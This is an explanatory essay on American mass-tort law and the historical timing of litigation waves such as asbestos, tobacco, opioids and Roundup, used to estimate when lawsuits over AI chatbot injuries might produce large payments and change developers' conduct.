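# What past mass-tort waves suggest about the timing and deterrent force of AI liability

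## What a mass tort is and how it moves through the courts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. A mass tort is a large body of injury claims against the same companies over the same product or conduct. The best-known American examples involve asbestos and tobacco, and later ones involve prescription drugs, opioids and social media. Each claimant has a separate injury and usually a separate lawsuit, but the claims depend on the same evidence about what the companies sold and knew, so courts handle much of the work together. A wave is the whole course of one mass tort, from the first suits to the last large payments.

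People have begun to sue AI developers over injuries they blame on chatbots. It is hard to predict when such suits might cost the developers serious money, and harder still to predict their deterrent force, meaning how much the expected liability changes a company's safety decisions. Past mass-tort waves are the obvious place to look for evidence. Nearly all of them occurred in the United States, where tort law is mostly state law and judges built most of it case by case.

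### What an injured person must prove

A hypothetical woman in Ohio ran a home humidifier every night for two winters. The machine came with disinfectant tablets for its tank. She now has scarring in her lungs and blames the mist.

Her simplest claim is negligence, which means carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff, the person who sues, must ordinarily prove. She must prove that the maker owed her a duty, in most settings a duty of reasonable care, and breached it. She must also prove that she suffered an injury that courts recognise; they are less willing to hear negligence claims over lost money alone. Finally, she must prove that the breach caused the injury, which means that she would have stayed well without the breach and that the maker could reasonably have anticipated that kind of harm.

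She can also sue in product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm from defective design, manufacture or warnings. Under strict product liability, she has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect injured her. She does not have to prove that the seller was careless, so most of the argument is about whether the product was defective.

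A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) gives the example of a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious. Mass torts mostly involve design and warning defects, because a fault shared by a whole product line can injure thousands of people.

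Courts use two tests for defective design. Both appear in the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), in which falling lumber struck a worker as he scrambled away from a high-lift loader. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, which most states call risk-utility, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. The worker's experts thought the loader should have had seat belts, while the maker's experts replied that belts would trap an operator who needed to get out fast. Courts use the risk-benefit test to settle disputes like this one.

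The arithmetic is simple when the numbers are known. Suppose a $4 filter would have kept the disinfectant out of the mist, and that one machine in 50,000 without it causes a $500,000 injury. The expected harm is $500,000 ÷ 50,000, or $10 per machine. That exceeds the price of the filter, so the design without it fails. If the filter cost $15 and there were no cheaper fix, the design would pass. In California, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

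The consumer-expectations test is easier for a plaintiff, because jurors can rely on their own experience and the maker may not answer with expert evidence on risks and benefits. But under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the judge must first decide whether ordinary users could form any expectations about the product's safety, given how it failed. Asbestos insulation has met that standard. A product's complexity does not by itself rule the test out.

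Strict liability is less strict for design claims than its name suggests. Most courts now judge designs by a risk-utility test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Courts decide negligence the same way, and *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018) describes the spread of risk-utility as a return to fault. For warnings, most courts hold a manufacturer responsible only for risks that it knew about or should have known about. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, attacks a harsher regime, in which a consumer who shows harm and cause gets paid however careful the manufacturer was. That is a fair description of the law on manufacturing defects. In a correction added later, the essay concedes that courts have shifted to risk-utility for design claims.

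A product liability claim also needs a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little case law on whether software counts as one, and the most common answer was that it does not unless it is part of a physical object. Sharkey would count AI as a product because it can do harm on a large scale, and cites courts that have let product liability claims proceed against social media platforms. A plaintiff can still sue for negligence whether or not AI counts as a product.

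### Who pays for the suit

The woman in Ohio will probably pay her lawyer nothing up front. Injury lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers (often about a third), and they usually advance the costs of the case. If she loses, the lawyer gets no fee and absorbs any costs already advanced.

This makes the lawyer an investor, and the client's claim alone is a poor investment. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 at trial. The expected fee is a third of the $200,000 expected recovery, or about $67,000. Proving that the mist scars lungs might cost $1 million in expert work and document review, so no sensible lawyer would take the case. If 1,000 clients share that evidence, the cost falls to $1,000 each and the same claim becomes attractive, though its merit has not changed. *Multidistrict Litigation and the Field of Dreams*, a law review article on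 how mass litigation attracts claims, stresses that a good claim can cost more to bring than it is likely to return.

Besides having more money than a typical plaintiff, a large manufacturer benefits from facing many suits. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019), drawing on the legal scholar Marc Galanter, explains that a company that expects to be back in court can spend on one case with later cases in mind. A plaintiff who sues once in her life has no later cases to plan for, but a lawyer with a thousand similar clients does.

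Outside investors supply some of the capital. According to *Third-Party Litigation Financing* (2022), a study by Congress's audit office, GAO, commercial funders typically put millions of dollars into a case or a law firm in return for part of the proceeds. Other funders advance individual plaintiffs small sums, usually under $10,000, for living expenses. A plaintiff who loses owes the funder nothing. But the money is expensive, and GAO heard that it can make plaintiffs hold out for a larger settlement so that they come out ahead after repaying the funder.

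### One claim, from filing to settlement

The woman's lawyer must file a complaint within the time limit under state law, often two or three years from the injury or its discovery. Some people in her position never file. Instead, their lawyers sign a tolling agreement with the company, which pauses the time limit while they wait. *Field of Dreams* reports that these unfiled claims sometimes outnumber the filed ones by orders of magnitude, so a count of lawsuits can badly understate how many claims a company faces.

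If similar suits are pending in several federal districts, a panel of seven judges can send them all to one judge, a process called multidistrict litigation, or MDL. MDL is meant to avoid duplicate discovery, prevent inconsistent rulings and save everyone's resources (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, 2019). Under the MDL statute, *28 U.S.C. § 1407*, the transfer covers only pretrial work, and any case still unresolved when that work ends goes back to the court it came from.

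Congress passed the statute in 1968. MDLs now hold more than half of all pending federal civil cases, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) listed 68,914 pending actions in the largest MDL, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, and 23,321 in the next largest, over hernia mesh, as of August 3, 2026.

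If the woman had sued in a California state court, her case might have joined a coordinated proceeding, known as a JCCP. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are one example. A party or a presiding judge petitions the state's Chief Justice, who names a judge to decide whether to combine the cases. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination*, that first appointment takes about 30 to 60 days. If the judge agrees, naming the trial judge takes roughly three more weeks, and a first conference must follow within 45 days. The important difference from an MDL is that, under section 404.1 of California's *Code of Civil Procedure*, one judge hears the cases "for all purposes", including trial.

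In the federal MDL, the judge has to organise hundreds of lawyers. No federal rule dealt specifically with this until the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted Rule 16.1, which took effect on December 1, 2025. The rule calls for an early conference. Before the conference, the parties report their views on who should lead for the plaintiffs, and on how and when each side will disclose the factual basis of its claims and defences. Most of the rule sets out what judges "should" do, so its effect will depend on how far they follow it.

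The company's first real chance to end the litigation is a motion to dismiss, in which it argues that the plaintiff has no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. The two most important defences at this stage are both federal. Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims. Depending on how Congress drafts a statute, it can displace all state law in a field or only part of it. A company that wins on either ground may end thousands of claims in one ruling.

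If the motion fails, discovery begins. Each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. The lead lawyers do this once for all plaintiffs, and the process often reveals internal company documents. The woman fills in a fact sheet about her humidifier and her illness. Judges tend to take the questions the cases share first, so nobody may look closely at her claim for years.

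The judge must then examine each expert's qualifications and methods before a jury hears the testimony, as Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision require. Plaintiffs in a case like this need experts to testify on whether the mist can cause lung scarring in anyone and whether it caused this woman's. If the judge excludes every expert on the first question, no plaintiff in the MDL can prove causation, and the wave may end.

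There are far too many surviving claims to try them all, so the judge may choose a few for bellwether trials, which are test trials that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. The verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs. *Bellwether Trials in MDL Proceedings* (Whitney 2019), a guide for MDL judges, treats these trials as one optional tool among several. An MDL judge cannot ordinarily try a case that came from another district, so bellwether trials of such cases require special arrangements.

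Bellwether verdicts are also an unrepresentative sample, so three or four of them may not show how strong a whole wave is. *Field of Dreams* explains that a company will overpay to settle a strong case before it reaches a bellwether jury, while the lead plaintiffs' lawyers will drop a case they could have tried in good faith, because a loss would lower the settlement value of all the others.

A plaintiff who wins a verdict may also have to wait for payment, because the defendant can appeal, and large awards tend to shrink. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. According to Hyperdimensional, the award was $21 million after several rounds of appeal.

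At some point the company may offer a global settlement, one deal meant to end all or nearly all claims in the wave. It will set criteria, such as proof of purchase and a diagnosis, and a formula for payment. The woman can accept the payment or refuse it and wait for her own trial back in Ohio. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and the rest can take several years or even decades.

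### Class actions and suits by states

Mass torts usually proceed as mass actions, in which many individual suits share a judge for a while, though news reports often call them class actions. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds every member who has not opted out. A judge must first find that the members' claims have enough in common. Judges seldom allow a class for personal injuries because the claims vary too much. Users of the same humidifier, for example, differ in how long they ran it, how ill they are and whether they smoked. *MDL Myths*, a history of multidistrict litigation (MDL), describes how MDLs became prominent while class actions receded as the main device for mass torts.

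The form of the litigation affects how much pressure a company faces, and when. In a class trial, a single verdict could decide whether the company survives. No one trial in an MDL resolves every plaintiff's claim, so the pressure builds through repeated verdicts, legal bills and new filings.

In a state attorney general action, the state's chief legal officer sues for penalties and court orders, usually under a consumer-protection statute. The attorney general typically has to show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, but not that the product made any particular person ill, which removes much of the dispute over medical causation. Penalties are often charged per violation, so they add up quickly for a product with millions of users. A settlement with the state generally does not end private injury claims, so a company can face both kinds of case at once.

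### The four lags

A lag is the time between two named events in a wave. Suppose the humidifier went on sale in 2010, the first buyer sued in 2016, a jury first found for a plaintiff in 2020, and the maker agreed to a global settlement in 2022. In 2018 it had replaced the tablets with a safer kind. Four lags describe this wave:

- Product launch to first suit: six years. Much of this can be latency, the time between exposure to a product and the appearance of the injury. The rest is the time it takes somebody to connect the two and find a lawyer.
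- First suit to first plaintiff's verdict: four years. The verdict counts even if a higher court later cuts or reverses it, because it is the first public sign of what a jury thinks a claim is worth.
- First suit to global settlement: six years. The clock stops when the parties announce the deal, though claimants may wait much longer for their money.
- First suit to a documented change in conduct: two years. The change needs a dated record, such as a recall, a redesign, a new warning label or a court order. The date alone cannot show that the lawsuits caused the change, since the humidifier's maker may have switched tablets because a regulator was asking questions or because sales were falling.

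## How long past waves took to produce large payments

Eight of the best-known American mass-tort waves took between 5 and 44 years to go from first suit to global settlement. The ninth row of the table is social media litigation, which began in 2022.

| Wave | Product launch | Prominent public evidence of harm | First suit | First plaintiff's verdict | First global settlement | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
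| Asbestos | 1858 | 1930 | 1966 | 1971 | 1986 | Over $3 billion (Johns-Manville only) |
| Tobacco | 1913 | 1950 | 1954 | 1988 | 1998 | $206 billion over 25 years |
| Dalkon Shield (contraceptive device) | 1971 | 1973 | c. 1973 | 1975 | 1988 | $2.475 billion |
| Vioxx (painkiller) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | $4.85 billion |
| Opioids | 1996 | 2000 | 2001 | 2019 (by a judge) | 2021 | $26 billion |
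| PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) | 1951 | 2000 | 1999 | 2015 | 2017 | $671 million |
| Roundup (weedkiller) | 1974 | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | Up to $10.9 billion |
| 3M earplugs (military) | c. 2000 | 2018 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | $6 billion |
| Social media | 2010 | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 (Meta only) | |

Several of these dates involve a choice. The asbestos row starts with the founding of Johns-Manville, which became the largest American producer. The date of public evidence is 1930 because doctors understood asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, well by then, according to *In Re Joint Eastern & Southern Dist. Asbestos Lit* (United States District Court, E. and S.D. New York, 1991). The opioid "verdict" is a judge's ruling against Johnson & Johnson in Oklahoma, and the first jury verdict came two years later. The 2017 PFAS settlement covered people who had drunk water polluted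 by one DuPont plant in West Virginia. Much larger settlements with public water suppliers, worth over $11 billion, followed in 2023.

None of the eight deals ended its wave. The Johns-Manville plan covered only one company, while *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) estimates that asbestos claims had cost businesses and insurers more than $70 billion by the end of 2002. The tobacco money went to states, and individual smokers could still sue.

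Counted in calendar years, the lags are as follows.

| Wave | Launch to first suit | First suit to first plaintiff's verdict | First suit to global settlement | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 108 | 5 | 20 | Latency |
| Tobacco | 41 | 34 | 44 | Hostile doctrine |
| Dalkon Shield | 2 | 2 | 15 | Hidden documents |
| Vioxx | 2 | 4 | 6 | Proof of causation |
| Opioids | 5 | 18 | 20 | Hostile doctrine |
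| PFAS | 48 | 16 | 18 | Hidden documents |
| Roundup | 41 | 3 | 5 | Proof of causation |
| 3M earplugs | 18 | 3 | 5 | Hidden documents |
| **Median of all eight** | 29.5 | 4.5 | 16.5 | |
| **Range of all eight** | 2–108 | 2–34 | 5–44 | |
| **Median without asbestos and tobacco** | 11.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | |
| **Range without asbestos and tobacco** | 2–48 | 2–18 | 5–20 | |

Without asbestos and tobacco, the median wait for a global settlement is six years shorter, at 10.5 years, but the median wait for a first verdict is only one year shorter. Counting the 2023 water deals as the global settlement for PFAS would lengthen that wave's wait to 24 years and raise the median for all eight waves to 17.5 years. The median without asbestos and tobacco would still be 10.5 years.

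None of the six waves took close to 10.5 years. Vioxx, Roundup and the earplugs took five or six, and the other three took 15 to 20. In each of the three faster waves, people with ordinary physical injuries sued essentially one company over one branded product. The Dalkon Shield litigation also fit that pattern but took 15 years, so the pattern is only a rough guide to speed.

These waves are also famous because they were large, and their size probably made them slower than most. According to *Asbestos Litigation*, a 2005 monograph from the research organisation RAND, suits in the usual toxic mass tort begin soon after the first evidence linking the product to a disease, and within a few years the litigation either collapses or ends in one or a few large settlements. RAND treats asbestos as the exception.

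### Asbestos

Johns-Manville's earliest plaintiffs included eleven of its own employees. The minutes of an April 1933 board meeting record a settlement with them on condition that their lawyers bring no more such claims. Two years later, an executive at another manufacturer, Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's attorney that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The New York district court also describes a study of textile workers that industry executives had requested from the insurer Metropolitan Life. X-rays showed signs of lung disease in 87% of those with more than fifteen years in the trade. The industry's influence delayed the study's publication for four years.

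State workers' compensation schemes then barred most employees from suing their employers, in exchange for payments to injured workers from a fund that employers financed, according to White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*. Asbestos producers lobbied for low payments and strict eligibility rules. Johns-Manville examined its workers but did not tell them when it found asbestosis.

That left workers who handled asbestos but were not employed by a company that made it, especially insulators in shipyards and refineries. Their diseases usually took 20 to 40 years to appear. Many state courts at first held that the time limit for suing started with the first exposure, so a worker's claim had expired by the time he fell ill.

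In December 1961, after twenty years as an insulator, Claude Tomplait asked the Texas accident board for compensation. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the board refused after a year of legal and medical examination. His lawyer, Ward Stephenson, sued eleven manufacturers on December 10, 1966. *Asbestos Litigation Service*, a page by the law firm Kazan, McClain, Satterley, Lyons, Greenwood & Oberman, counts this as the first asbestos product suit. The jury found for the manufacturers in May 1969.

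Five months later Stephenson sued on behalf of one of Tomplait's co-workers, Clarence Borel. Borel had worked with insulation since 1936. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. A doctor noticed that his X-rays were cloudy in 1964, and a biopsy in January 1969 showed asbestosis. He died before the trial.

In 1971, the jury set damages at $79,436.24. It found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it also found Borel negligent, which defeated the negligence claim under Texas law at the time. His widow won only on strict liability, a theory the Texas Supreme Court had not adopted until 1967, so she would probably have lost on the same facts ten years earlier.

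The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld the award in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). It held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field and required it to test its products. Borel had breathed dust from many companies' products over 33 years, and nobody could establish whose dust had made him ill, a problem of proof that had protected the industry. The court let the jury hold the six remaining companies jointly liable, so any one of them could owe the full balance.

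The award was small, but other lawyers could reuse the rule. By White's count, plaintiffs filed another 25,000 suits over the following decade. Payments came more slowly than the suits. By August 1982 Johns-Manville had disposed of about 3,570 claims at an average cost of $20,000, or roughly $71 million in total, compared with the company's net worth of $830 million.

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy that month because of the claims it expected. Smith (1990), writing in *Resolving Asbestos Claims* as director of the trust that later paid the victims, reports that the company then faced more than 16,500 suits, with over 400 new ones each month, and an estimated liability above $2 billion. Smith finds some evidence for the view that the company's auditors forced it to file. They wanted the future claims recorded on the balance sheet, and adding a liability that large would have allowed lenders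 to demand early repayment. If so, the forecast of liability harmed the company more than sixteen years of actual payments had.

Johns-Manville's bankruptcy froze every suit against it, and the company paid no asbestos claims for six years. The 1986 reorganisation plan created a trust to pay them, but appeals delayed its start until November 28, 1988. By then, people who had filed claims before the bankruptcy had waited between 6 and 12 years. The trust paid out over $600 million in its first year, more than eight times what the company had spent on claims before 1982.

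### Tobacco

In 1950, researchers in the United States and Britain published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the first suit against a cigarette company followed in 1954. Over the next four decades, plaintiffs brought roughly 800 cases and collected nothing.

Early tobacco juries sometimes accepted the medical evidence and still found for the company. In 1960 a Florida jury decided that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's fatal lung cancer, but that American Tobacco could not have foreseen it. Once the danger was too well known for that defence, the companies argued that smokers knew about it and had chosen to smoke. The health warnings that Congress required from 1966 strengthened this argument.

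Strict liability, which saved the claim in the Borel case, did little for smokers. Both outcomes depended on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. A comment on that section states that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. The same rule produced opposite results for asbestos and cigarettes, even though both caused lung cancer after decades of exposure and both industries had concealed evidence.

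Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued three cigarette companies in 1983. In 1988, after her death, a jury awarded her husband $400,000 against one of them, Liggett, the first such award against a cigarette company. The jury put 80% of the responsibility on her. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law on cigarette warnings preempted some of the family's claims but left others open, including fraud. The family then dropped the case. Cost was a major reason such cases ended this way. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted that the industry won by making the other side spend all its money.

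In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could not easily blame the plaintiff's own choices. The same month, newspapers published leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson showing that its top lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963. Other states soon sued too.

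Four states settled separately with tobacco companies in 1997 and 1998, and the remaining 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. No state had won a verdict. *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations* (Spiro, Witcher and colleagues, 1999), a survey of 50 mass torts for the federal courts, noted that the value of a state's claim had still become fairly fixed. It calls tobacco litigation as a whole "a rolling wave of immature litigation", meaning that verdicts and settlements had not yet given the claims stable values.

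The 1998 tobacco settlement came 44 years after the first suit, in 1954, and four and a half years after Mississippi's suit, the first to use the legal theory that worked.

### Opioids

Purdue Pharma began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and reports of widespread abuse appeared by 2000. Addicted patients started suing in 2001. Most lost, many before trial. Purdue argued that the patients had misused the drug or obtained it illegally, and that a doctor's decision to prescribe it stood between the company's marketing and the patient. Jurors tended to have little sympathy for people addicted to drugs, which also made lawyers reluctant to take the cases.

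West Virginia sued in 2001 as well, and settled in 2004 for $10 million. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The company and three executives together paid about $634 million. Even this criminal conviction did not set off a mass tort. Overdose deaths continued to rise, but for several more years the industry faced no litigation large enough to threaten it.

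Lawyers sued again in 2014, and as in the states' tobacco suits, their clients were governments rather than people who had used the product. Two California counties and the city of Chicago sued drug manufacturers that year, and thousands of other local governments, states and tribes followed. They sought the cost of treatment, policing and foster care, often claiming that the companies had created a public nuisance, an old legal theory about interference with a community's health or safety.

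The federal cases went to an MDL in Ohio in December 2017. The judge pressed for a settlement from the start. He ordered the Drug Enforcement Administration to hand over its records of opioid shipments, which let each county see which companies had supplied its pharmacies and how many pills they had sent. In August 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, a sum he later reduced to $465 million. Two Ohio counties settled that October, just before the MDL's first trial.

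In July 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest American drug distributors offered $26 billion, payable over as long as 18 years, to settle opioid suits. The offer came 20 years after the first suits and seven years after the first of the new government suits. The companies agreed to pay before appeals courts had decided whether the legal theory was sound. In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

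### What caused the delays

Latency, the delay between exposure and illness, explains most of the wait for a first asbestos suit, but it explains less of the time between a first suit and large payments. Roundup had been on sale for 41 years before the first suit, and a global settlement followed five years later. The Dalkon Shield's injuries often appeared quickly, yet that wave took three times as long after its first suit. Latency can still slow a settlement, because a company that pays today's claimants cannot be sure how many more people will fall ill.

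In six of the eight waves, the first suit came within a year of prominent public evidence of harm. In one of those, the PFAS wave, it came before most people had heard of the chemicals. The gap was four years for tobacco and 36 for asbestos. The short gaps partly reflect hindsight. A small Swedish study linked Roundup's main ingredient to cancer in 1999, but people remember 2015, when a World Health Organization agency classified the ingredient as probably carcinogenic and the suits began.

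Causation is hardest to prove when the injury is common. Mesothelioma is a cancer with few known causes other than asbestos, so a diagnosis is almost enough to identify asbestos as the cause. Heart attacks have many causes, and Merck could tell each Vioxx jury that the plaintiff had been overweight or had smoked. A clinical trial published in 2000 had found more heart attacks among Vioxx users than among users of another painkiller, but Merck attributed the difference to a protective effect of the other drug. A second clinical trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, led Merck to withdraw the drug in 2004, and a jury first found for a plaintiff eleven months later.

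Under a 2004 settlement, PFAS plaintiffs in West Virginia and Ohio agreed to wait while a panel of epidemiologists studied residents near DuPont's plant. DuPont paid for the panel and agreed not to dispute that the chemical could cause any disease for which the panel found a probable link. The panel finished in 2012, having found probable links to six diseases, and the first verdict followed in 2015. But hidden documents account for more of the total delay, since DuPont had known for decades that the chemical was in local drinking water. That knowledge became public because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying, found a lawyer who demanded the company's files.

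Concealment also prolonged the Dalkon Shield wave. Its manufacturer, A.H. Robins, sold the device in the United States for only about three years, and Spiro and colleagues found no real doubt that it caused the injuries. The first award, in 1975, was $85,000. By 1985 a single verdict had passed $9 million, as plaintiffs gathered evidence that Robins had dropped or hidden unfavourable studies and, according to one court record, "consigned hundreds of documents to the furnace." Robins went bankrupt that year. In the earplug wave, the key document was a test report from 2000 describing a problem with the fit. A competitor's dispute with 3M uncovered it, and veterans began suing within months of a 2018 federal settlement that made the allegations public.

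Hostile legal doctrine delayed the tobacco and opioid waves the longest. In both, courts and juries blamed the user, and the litigation advanced only after governments replaced users as plaintiffs. In asbestos, the law changed between exposure and trial. The Cato Institute complained in 1982 that exposures from the 1930s and 1940s had reached court only after legal doctrine and medical understanding had become vastly different. The complaint is fair about doctrine, since Borel depended on strict liability, but much weaker about medicine for companies that had commissioned research in the 1930s and kept the results to themselves.

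Plaintiffs' lack of capital made every other obstacle worse, though it was not the main cause of delay in any of the eight waves. RAND reports that early asbestos claims cost far more to bring than ordinary injury claims, and that some of the few lawyers who took them ran substantial personal financial risks. Lawyers in later waves drew on money and experience from earlier ones. Ronald Motley, one of the victims' lawyers in the 1991 Manville case, went on to represent states against the tobacco companies, and a partner in his firm helped lead the opioid MDL.

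### Whether waves are speeding up

At first sight, later waves reached a global settlement faster. The three that began before 1980 took 15, 20 and 44 years, with a median of 20. The five that began in 1999 or later took 5, 5, 6, 18 and 20 years, with a median of 6.

The comparison makes recent waves look faster than they are, because the table includes a recent wave only if it has already settled. A wave that began in 2018 and takes 18 years won't appear until 2036. The talcum powder litigation against Johnson & Johnson, for example, began with a suit in 2009 and is still unfinished, and its federal MDL is still the largest in the country. Adding talc to the recent group as a wave of at least 17 years gives 5, 5, 6, 17 or more, 18 and 20. This raises the median from 6 to at least 11.5 years, which removes most of the apparent acceleration.

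The time from first suit to first plaintiff's verdict is a better test, since even the slow recent waves have reached one. That time was 2, 5 and 34 years in the three older waves, and 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 16 and 18 years in the recent ones, which include talc (first plaintiff's verdict in 2013) and social media. The median falls from 5 years to 4, which is too small a change to mean much with so few waves.

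Some earlier waves also settled quickly. The federal suits over Agent Orange, a herbicide that the American military used in Vietnam, went to one judge in 1979 and settled for $180 million in 1984 without a verdict. The litigation over fen-phen, a combination of diet drugs, moved even faster. Users began suing in 1997, when studies linked the drugs to heart valve damage. Spiro and colleagues still classed the litigation as immature at the end of 1998, but within a year the main manufacturer had agreed to pay $3.75 billion.

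The time from the first plaintiff's verdict to a settlement or bankruptcy plan does seem to have shortened. It was 15 years for Johns-Manville, 13 for the Dalkon Shield, and 10 for the states that sued the tobacco companies. In the five recent waves that settled, it was between 16 and 28 months. Talc is an exception, still unresolved after 13 years, but including it leaves the median for recent waves at about two years. The most likely explanation is that plaintiffs' lawyers can now gather tens of thousands of claims before the first trial, so a defendant can estimate from a single loss what a very large group might cost.

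This finding covers only waves in which the defendant eventually paid. A company that expects to win on appeal has good reason to refuse to settle, so a first verdict in a new wave does not guarantee a settlement in two years.

### Which delays apply to AI

Latency should matter little for the injuries now reaching court. Someone can start using a chatbot and come to harm within weeks, and the chat logs record the date and wording of every exchange. A family with access to the logs also knows which product the person used, whereas Borel's widow could not tell which company's dust had killed him. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, about two years after the service opened to the public. Vioxx and the Dalkon Shield also drew their first suits about two years after launch. Slower harms, such as a gradual loss of skills or social contact, could still take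 years to show.

Proving causation is likely to be the main obstacle in suicide and violence cases. Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so among 100 million users at average risk, about 14,000 suicides a year would be expected even if the chatbot had no effect. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, which would make a simple comparison of users with non-users misleading.

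If a chatbot supplied a suicide method or discouraged someone from seeking help, the conversation itself is evidence in that case, as a doctor's bad advice would be, so the plaintiff may not need epidemiology. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they recognise exceptions. Violence against others adds a further step, since the victim may never have used the product and the attacker committed a crime. These defence arguments resemble the ones that defeated opioid patients' lawsuits for more than a decade.

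Hidden documents could also cause delay. Families may have the conversations with the model, but only the developer has its internal test results and the messages in which staff discussed whether the model was safe to release. Plaintiffs usually get those through discovery, so a long fight over a motion to dismiss delays every part of the case that depends on them. Developers have grounds for such a fight because questions about Section 230 and whether software is a product are still open. Lack of capital is a much smaller problem than it was for Stephenson in 1966, because experienced firms and outside funders are already looking for cases.

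If individual plaintiffs fail on causation, the tobacco and opioid waves suggest that the next pressure would come from governments. A state suing under its consumer-protection law would not have to prove why any one person died. Governments took four and a half years to reach a national settlement with the tobacco companies and seven to reach one over opioids, counting from the first suits of the type that succeeded.

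## How claims accumulate and are settled

The first lawyers to sue over a product pay for work that later ones can reuse. They have to obtain the company's files, find scientists who will testify and defeat the motion to dismiss before anyone knows whether a jury will side with them. Once the files are public and a jury has awarded damages, another lawyer can bring the same claim with copies of the exhibits, a transcript of the experts' testimony and a rough idea of what a win is worth. Filings therefore tend to stay low for years and then surge.

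The 2018 federal settlement that prompted the first earplug suits against 3M cost the company only $9.1 million, according to Expert Institute's *3M to Pay $6 Billion to Settle Lawsuits Over U.S. Military Earplugs*. By October 2019, the federal multidistrict litigation held about 600 injury suits, according to Neural IT, a company that sells services to law firms. By June 2023, plaintiffs had filed 336,995 suits, according to court figures in Quartz (2023).

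Lawyers find many of these claimants by advertising on television and social media. Some firms buy the names of likely clients from marketing companies, or give other lawyers a share of the fee for referrals. Outside funders cover part of the cost. Publicity can also push people to sue sooner, because the time limit for suing may start when they learn the cause of their injury.

Consolidation then makes each claim cheap to file. In the earplug MDL, one master complaint set out all the allegations, and a new plaintiff could adopt the relevant ones on a short form. Similarly, in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig*, Weinstein and Lifland (2002), the judges supervising the Manville trust, found that electronic filing let lawyers submit multiple claims "at almost no cost", and that fees from earlier cases paid for advertising and mass medical screening.

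### McGovern's theory of elastic mass torts

The best-known account of these surges comes from Francis McGovern, a law professor who helped judges manage many of them as a court-appointed special master. In *Resolving Mature Mass Tort Litigation* (1989), he proposed ways to handle what he called mature mass torts, in which lawyers have finished most of the discovery, judges have decided the main legal questions and several juries have returned verdicts. Trial outcomes are roughly predictable by then, so McGovern thought courts could safely resolve the remaining claims in bulk.

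He later saw a flaw in this plan. *The Defensive Use of Federal Class Actions in Mass Torts* (McGovern, 1997) calls a mass tort elastic if the number of plaintiffs grows when claims become easier to resolve. An air crash is inelastic because the passenger list limits the number of claims. Asbestos was highly elastic because millions of people had worked near it. McGovern described asbestos law as an investment business in which a firm paid for X-ray screening, settled the resulting claims quickly with the most willing defendants, and used the proceeds to pursue the others. He warned judges who wanted to clear their backlogs: "If you build a superhighway, there will be a traffic jam."

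Suppose a weak claim will settle for $12,000, of which the lawyer keeps a third, or $4,000. If it costs $5,000 to find the client and prepare the claim, the lawyer will turn it down. If screening and a shared complaint cut the cost to $500, the lawyer will want thousands of such claims. Delay makes such claims less attractive, because $4,000 paid six years from now is worth only about $1,730 today to an investor who expects a 15% annual return.

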